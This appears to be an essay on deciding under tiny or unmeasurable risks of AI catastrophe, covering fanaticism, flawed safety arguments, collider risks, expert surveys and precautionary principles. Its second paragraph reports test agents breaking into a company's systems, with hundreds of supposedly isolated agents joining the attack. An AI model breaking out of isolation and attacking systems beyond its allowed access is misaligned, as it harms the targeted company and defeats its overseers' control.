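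The evidence from 2026 is divided. The economy has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson sets out their position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their response to him in May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reports that he agrees with them about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some seemingly vulnerable jobs. But national averages can hide losses among particular groups, and slow change so far doesn't rule out faster change later. Some evidence also suggests that research is hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers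 who had worked on the questions rejected both results, though two cases can't show how long that limitation will last.

The evidence on safety supports Narayanan and Kapoor less well. Thompson thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience would work better, but they accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the incident to discuss gaps in reporting rules.

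Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but this attack came from a test, so slow adoption gave no protection. The attack wasn't a catastrophe, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can find and correct such failures. Still, we can learn very little from good employment figures about what agents might do inside the company that builds them.

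### Losses that nobody can recover from

Resilience can make a catastrophe less likely, but it can't help anyone recover from extinction. Framing the future as a choice between extinction and utopia is useful because it directs attention to losses that can't be reversed. Hospitals can withdraw a faulty sepsis tool, and its makers can learn from the patients it failed, although that doesn't undo the harm to those patients. After a permanent loss of human control, nobody could use what they had learned to correct the mistake.

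This is also why a remote danger can deserve public discussion alongside present ones. *Nature*'s editors had called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Kasirzadeh relies on permanence too, since the collapse she describes differs from other social crises in that civilisation never recovers. A regulator with no view on utopia can leave most faulty hiring software to the courts, but still demand evidence in advance about a system that might cause a collapse the courts would not survive.

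## Risks that are tiny or cannot be measured

Experts may tell a regulator that a technology has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an irreversible disaster, which still gives a large expected loss if the stakes are large enough. Or they may have no way to measure the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts both difficulties among four major challenges to *expected utility theory*, the view that a rational person maximises expected value on her own scale of how good the outcomes are. The two problems are separate, since a tiny risk can be easy to calculate, like the chance that a lottery ticket will win. The chance of a world war this decade isn't tiny, but nobody can calculate it.

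### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue, an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Suppose the wallet is worth 100 happy days to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the stranger has magical powers and will keep his word. If the stranger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal should hand it over. He can escape by trusting the stranger less as the offer grows, but only if his trust shrinks at least as fast as the offer increases.

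Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles *fanaticism*. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it formally as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some value U so large that a probability p of getting U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept this, because any U greater than u/p is large enough.

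Harris's *Summary* of a paper on the subject describes a donor with £1,500. She can buy mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, or fund a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but it has the higher expected value if it might create enough lives.

### Reckless or timid

Maximizing expected value has unpleasant consequences when probabilities are very small, but Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every alternative does too.

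In one thought experiment, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of good life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving her ten years and otherwise gives her nothing. She accepts, as most people would. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of her new chance, and keeps offering swaps on the same terms. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die today, because her chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is less than one in 10²¹.

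If each swap is an improvement and the improvements add up, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this result *reckless*. Under a *timid* theory, she should stop at some point, refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is worse than the first. That denies *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Few people want to give that up, since a dealer could then sell them the same tickets in a circle and charge a fee each time.

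A ceiling on utility makes a theory timid. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone a hundred times as rich as the average American has a utility of 6.99, and the ceiling is 7. She would refuse a 0.15 percent risk of death no matter how much extra wealth she was offered. This seems prudent when a rich person would only gain more money, but a planner with a similar ceiling might also refuse a very slightly higher risk no matter how many additional people it would save, which seems much less prudent.

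### Should we ignore very small probabilities?

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He relies partly on the *St Petersburg game*, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. If each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, maximising expected utility would require her to pay everything she owns to play, and she would very probably end up destitute. Monton concludes that we shouldn't maximise expected utility.

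His rule solves both the player's problem and Pascal's, but it needs a way of deciding what counts as one possibility. We can divide a 1 percent danger into a trillion slightly different versions, each with a probability of one in 10¹⁴. If we ignore each version because it is so improbable, we ignore the whole danger. Grouping similar outcomes avoids this, but then the result depends on how we group them.

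Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different justification, based on what people can know rather than how much they should value things. It suits Pascal's case well because he has no evidence on whether the stranger's chance is one in 10¹⁵ or one in 10²⁵, which makes any calculation that depends on the difference worthless.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism causes worse problems than accepting it. One is extreme sensitivity to trivial differences. If we ignore probabilities below one in a trillion, a chance of saving billions of people can outweigh almost anything if it is just above that cutoff, but counts for nothing if it is just below. Other ways of avoiding fanaticism make our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. The same objection was raised to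 putting a ceiling on the value of the future. Often we would also have to prefer one option while knowing that learning more about those events would make us prefer the other, whatever we learned.

Rejecting fanaticism means giving up some of these abstract principles. That is a serious drawback, and it makes fanaticism hard to dismiss as a simple mistake. But someone could reasonably be more confident that Pascal should keep his wallet than that any of these principles is true.

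The problems with tiny probabilities matter little when the risk is several percent. A patient can refuse a drug that kills one person in twenty without having a theory of tiny probabilities. *Big bang, low bar* answers people who might dismiss worries about AI as Pascal's mugging by noting that the probabilities people actually claim are very far from tiny.

Even when a catastrophe is fairly likely, one person's chance of preventing it may be tiny. If the risk is 10 percent, a single donor might lower it by only one part in a hundred billion. An argument that she should do this rather than buy mosquito nets may then rest on a minute chance of saving an enormous number of future lives. The case for action by a government that could lower the same risk by a percentage point doesn't depend on such a small chance. Petra Kosonen argues, in a paper summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum, that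 ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. Donors at least have a reason to consider their combined effect, because if a million of them each ignore a negligible contribution, they may leave undone something that had a good chance of working.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a report says an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, this is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

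P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. This figure is P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is, then the possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the overall risk. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

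Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. One statistical model of medical research suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the top journals do. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. Neither figure applies directly to a report on the end of the world, which many more people will check. But bringing the chance of error down to one in a billion would take a great deal of checking.

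The correction hardly matters for larger risks, since it might move an estimate from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. For very small risks, it nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. A second, independent argument for safety helps a lot, since both arguments would have to be wrong.

P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A bridge may be sound even if an engineer made a mistake in proving that it will hold. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their formula implies we shouldn't drop a pencil, because no proof that this is safe could be infallible. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That seems right, and it means the formula gives a reason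 for caution only where someone can describe a mechanism for the disaster. The strength of that reason depends on how plausible the mechanism is apart from the argument that may have failed.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this couldn't happen, and work on the bomb continued. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up a detailed calculation showing that the burning air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could produce it, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

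If the argument that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere was sound, the risk was practically zero, so most of the remaining risk came from the chance that the argument was flawed. Scientists at Los Alamos, where Teller had worked on the ignition problem, made an error of this kind in the 1954 nuclear test called Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

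Showing that a fire will go out is easier than predicting the size of an explosion, because a calculation that overestimates every danger can still show that the fire goes out. So the ignition argument may have been much more reliable than the Castle Bravo forecast. But suppose a physicist in 1945 had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument had a serious omission, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ignition if it did. The overall risk would have been one in a million, or about 2,300 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, a small number compared with the deaths in the war.

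Particle colliders raise the same problem without a war to justify the risk. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that if these made dangerous strangelets, we would see many more stars exploding. It had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

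Part of the wider safety case did turn out to have a flaw. Physicists had taken the Earth's long survival as evidence that such disasters don't happen. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, because observers exist only on planets that have survived. They corrected the argument using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case therefore supports both sides, since the experts had missed something important, but their conclusion survived and the estimated risk was lower than before.

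Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would make a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that got stuck in the Earth without harming it. Even if they had no charge, any kind that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

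Ord and colleagues thought this layered argument was much stronger than a single one, but still not enough on its own. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a risk below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. It seems plausible that the figure is lower than 0.15 percent, because a disaster needs several unlikely things to be true of physics at once, but they wanted someone to defend this kind of judgement explicitly.

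According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the physics is wrong, the total risk stays below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk in that case is below 10⁻³⁶. Anyone who wants to follow Monton and round such a risk down to zero should first add the risk from possible errors in the argument, then check whether the total is still small enough to ignore.

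### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Advanced AI has no comparable calculation to correct, because no accepted theory gives a probability that it will cause extinction. The available estimates are people's judgements.

Some of the largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled them since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The latest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median answer of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and an average of 18.3 percent. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers with papers at leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the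 analysis included 1,580 people after screening.

The spread of researchers' estimates matters more than the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the estimates were at or below 1 percent and a quarter were at or above 25 percent. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, 10 percent growth alone would justify a risk of up to 4.9 percent, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent would go ahead and one who puts it at 10 percent would refuse. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would be 29 percent, and even a researcher who puts the risk at 25 percent would go ahead. The comparison is rough because the survey covers all future AI advances rather than one launch, and includes disempowerment as well as death.

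A reader of Hanania's article commented that the policy should be much the same whether the risk is estimated at 2 percent or 17 percent: reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. That is a good argument for spending on safety, but the two estimates can still lead to opposite decisions about whether to launch. Another reader pointed out that some optimists' estimates may be low because they expect governments to restrict the technology, in which case those estimates are not a reason to leave the technology unrestricted.

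Forecasters have generally been less worried. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, specialists in an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, put it at about a tenth of that. Their records are on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

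Some alarming numbers concern much smaller disasters. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and that the categories overlap, so the percentages should not be added.

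There are also good reasons to distrust the answers themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about the field and that answers change a lot with the wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed the existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. On the other hand, researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the latest sample probably includes too few of them. One such researcher, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,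 puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Agreement on a number can also be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for researchers in 2023. This agreement adds little evidence about the risk, because the models were probably trained on text that included the surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

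Some specialists refuse to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematicians put it at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. In an interview quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

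These surveys make it hard to justify treating the risk as one in a billion, though they can't establish that it is 10 percent rather than 2 or 30. Even someone who is 90 percent sure that the worried researchers are completely wrong, but thinks the risk is 10 percent otherwise, should estimate the overall risk at 1 percent.

### The dismal theorem

An average over uncertain probabilities is usable here because the loss has a fixed size. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman described a case in which such an average is unusable. His *dismal theorem*, developed for climate change, needs two assumptions. The first is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does in Jones's formula when γ is 2. The second is that the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses get larger, which statisticians call a *fat tail*. Weitzman thought we should expect fat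 tails when we know little, because we can't determine from a limited record how variable the world is.

For example, let utility be 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption equal to 1. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 0.1 percent chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01 percent chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The 1/c term is 10 in the first case, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Multiplied by its probability, each case contributes 0.1, so the expected loss grows without limit as more cases are included. If the probabilities instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the contributions would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and would add up to only about 0.11. Nobody could tell from records of ordinary bad years which pattern is right. Weitzman's model implies that society should give up almost anything today to secure a little consumption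 in the worst futures.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this assumes people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of losing everything. If that were true, they would spend nearly all their income on guarding against asteroids, and they plainly don't. This objection resembles the one to fanaticism, with unlimited losses in place of unlimited gains. Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail for temperature needn't mean a fat tail for consumption, since governments can cut emissions faster if they learn that the climate is more sensitive than they hoped.

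A floor on utility works well against the example. Utility reaches zero, the value Jones gives to death, when consumption falls to a seventh of today's level. If nothing can be worse than death, the most anyone can lose is 6 units of utility, and all the disasters together reduce expected utility by only about 0.07. Weitzman accepted that a floor makes the answer finite, but he pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the floor is. Death is a reasonable floor for people now alive, but on the impersonal view the floor is much lower, and a permanent tyranny or a world of vast suffering could push it lower still.

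## Precaution, worst cases and risk aversion

When nobody can reliably quantify a danger, governments often turn to the *precautionary principle*, or "better safe than sorry". At least fourteen international documents contained some form of it by the time the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The forms range from a truism to a near-ban on anything new, so two governments can both endorse the principle and still disagree widely about what it requires.

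### Weak and strong precaution

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify doing nothing about it. Governments adopted a version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, they may not put off cost-effective measures to prevent it just because the science is incomplete. By the same reasoning, a government could require safety tests for a new AI system before anyone had proved it dangerous.

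Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but still sees some use in stating it. Nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll agreed that we should take no costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The weak form doesn't settle how much precaution to take, and Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify only more research, better evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and strong evidence might justify regulation.

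The strong form of the principle forbids an activity until its proposer has shown that it is safe. A group of scientists, officials and activists moved towards this at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, when they put the burden of proof on the proposer and dropped Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. How strict this is depends on what the proposer has to prove. The president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that risky activities should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". No one could prove that about a superintelligence or a new vaccine. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a more attainable standard, under which the proposer has to show only that there is no "appreciable" risk.

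### When refraining is dangerous too

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option. Suppose a regulator must forbid anything that might do serious harm. A new drug might poison people, so she must forbid its sale. But patients might die without the drug, so she must also forbid keeping it off the market.

He thinks people find the strong form useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, they assume nature is safer than technology, and they focus on the dangers that come easily to mind. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. The principle can't explain the difference, since it applies equally to both dangers.

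The objection applies well to advanced AI. A launch might kill everyone, but refusing to launch leaves the background hazard in place, and a ban might need an enforcement agency powerful enough to become a tyranny. The objection is weaker for a particle collider, since leaving it switched off exposed nobody to a comparable disaster. There the strong form clearly forbids ever running the machine, because no safety argument is beyond doubt, though that answer is perhaps unreasonable.

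In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle by requiring precautions to be proportional. Proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Suppose a government bans superintelligence because there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause an existential catastrophe. If there is also a plausible way for the ban to cause one, the same rule forbids the ban, and the government has to adopt a more demanding rule, perhaps one that requires stronger evidence. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the government should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects. It should therefore choose safety tests over a ban if the tests would avert the same danger.

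This removes the contradiction, but people who disagree about AI will disagree about which rule a ban passes. Someone who thinks a tyrannical enforcement agency is far-fetched will say that the evidence counts only against the technology, while someone who fears governments more than AI will say that it counts only against the ban. Under Steel's test, both must at least apply the same standard of evidence to the ban as to the technology.

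The philosopher Max More wants to replace precaution with a *proactionary principle*. He values the freedom to innovate very highly, counts the benefits people forgo as a harm of any restriction, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict. The principle corrects a real bias toward overlooking forgone benefits, since nobody can identify the patients who die because a drug was never invented. It works well for delivery robots, because a regulator can wait for the first few accidents and then write the rules. If a technology could cause extinction, waiting for an accident might leave nobody alive to regulate it. More also wants restrictions to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and if that condition takes priority over the burden of proof, his position may be fairly close to Steel's.

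### Choosing by the worst case

Some defenders of strong precaution base it on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In the earlier example, forgoing the technology is worth 100 for certain, and launching leads to either 200 or 0. Under maximin we should forgo the technology, even if success were worth a trillion and the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

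The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for a theory of justice. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule leads to absurd decisions. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires her to take the dull job.

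The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends it for a limited class of cases, using conditions he takes from Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they can't accept.

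The case of Harsanyi's New Yorker doesn't meet these conditions, because airline crashes are well documented and she cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes, since anyone can invent a catastrophe. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other writers impose the same restriction under different names, such as the "anti-paranoia requirement".

The possibility that a collider would destroy the Earth meets most of the conditions of Gardiner's principle. The outcome is plainly unacceptable. Most people could live without the physics, although Aaronson, whose Faust parameter is 2 percent, might disagree. Estimates of the probability are unreliable because the safety argument could contain a mistake. But several independent arguments suggest that the catastrophe probably isn't realistic, so the principle gives no reason to leave the machine off. The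 decision therefore depends on whether the catastrophe is realistic, and deciding that is a rough judgement of probability.

With advanced AI, the lack of reliable probabilities is easier to establish, since experts disagree so widely. A catastrophe also seems realistic enough to count. The harder condition to meet is that people care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee by refraining. A woman who will die in five years without a cure doesn't regard a cure as a small gain, because refraining guarantees her only death. On the impersonal view, launching now rather than in fifty years gains much less, so the condition is nearly met. Gardiner's principle therefore supports delay better than it supports a permanent ban, and only for people who take that view.

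Maximin also needs an option that avoids the unacceptable outcome. If humanity could realistically die out in an engineered pandemic while waiting for a safer AI, the worst outcome of waiting is extinction too. Because maximin ignores probabilities, it then ranks launching and waiting as equal, even if one is more likely to lead to extinction.

### Reserving precaution for catastrophes

Philosophers increasingly defend a precautionary principle that applies only to possible catastrophes, as Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. Sunstein proposed one in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he supports precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds: people sometimes fail to see how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits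 in the distant future, and sometimes there are no probabilities to work with. Anyone who maximises expected value can accept the first two, because misjudgement and delay both lead governments to do less than expected value would justify. Only the missing probabilities could be a reason to do more than that.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues go further in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified crops. They define *ruin* as an unrecoverable loss, and point out that a small chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if repeated often enough. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. Similarly, a gambler who keeps risking bankruptcy will eventually have to stop playing, even if the bets pay well on average. Taleb and colleagues would therefore forbid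 risks of worldwide ruin without weighing them against benefits. They think this covers genetically modified crops, which can spread everywhere, but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents stay fairly local.

The argument works well against a policy of accepting a small existential risk whenever a new technology looks profitable, since each decision can seem sensible even though the policy as a whole is fatal. It works less well against a single launch, because the background hazard is also a repeated chance of ruin. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year and a successful superintelligence would end it, a launch with a 10 percent risk of extinction gives humanity a much better chance of lasting 1,000 years than never launching. The mathematics of ruin can therefore support launching, though it would support waiting first if a few decades of research could cut the 10 percent risk to 1 percent.

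### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

All these principles leave out a simpler attitude, which is wanting to give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does, even when the probabilities are known exactly. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this attitude is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out the best-known theory of this kind, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Take an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, and P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃. Then:

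risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r runs from 0 to 1 and describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 percent chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

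Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 species. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable. Diminishing returns, which Jones's γ measures, can't explain this choice, because Sheila enjoys the hundredth species as much as the first. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 species to her.

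The theory also fits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 percent chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice gives the second, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, but someone with r(p) = p² can. If $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million, she values the first gamble at 0.99 times the certain $1 million and rejects it. On the same scale, she values the 10 percent chance of $5 million at 0.02 and the 11 percent chance of $1 million at 0.012, so she prefers the chance of $5 million.

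Some philosophers dispute that such preferences are rational. Rachael Briggs has argued, as Pettigrew once did, that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak replied to both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

In Bostrom's choice between 40 more years of life and a gamble for 1,400, the weighting r(p) = p² makes launching worthwhile only if (1 − x)² × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk of death. The break-even risk is then 1 − √(40/1,400), or 83 percent, compared with 97 percent unweighted. If success brings only 60 years, the break-even risk is 18 percent, compared with 33 percent unweighted. The 40 and 1,400 years are averages, but this doesn't change the results if the yearly chance of death is constant, because the weighting then halves the value of both lifespans and their ratio stays the same.

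Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is roughly the most caution that is reasonable. If r is a power of p, this means an exponent of about 2.6, and the two break-even risks become 75 percent and 15 percent. So even a very cautious person should accept a large risk of death for a 1,400-year life, if she values each of those years as much as a year now. The weighting has more effect on decisions that were already close. When the break-even risk is only a few percent, it roughly halves if r is p squared, so Jones's limit for fast growth would drop from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent.

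### Could caution favour extinction?

These results can change completely if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which makes extinction slightly less likely, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and makes extinction more likely by the same amount. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and assigns illustrative probabilities to four futures. The last column shows the weight each future gets if r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less risk aversion than squaring. With this function, Sheila would value her gamble at about 35 birds.

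| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund is far better by expected value. If a donation to it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, it adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But the cautious donor gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more probable, and she minds the extra misery more than she values the extra happiness, so she should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

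Pettigrew then argues that even a donor with no aversion to risk may have to do the same. He describes eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when our choices could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so anyone who chooses on their behalf may have to choose cautiously.

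He doesn't recommend acting on this. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the premises.

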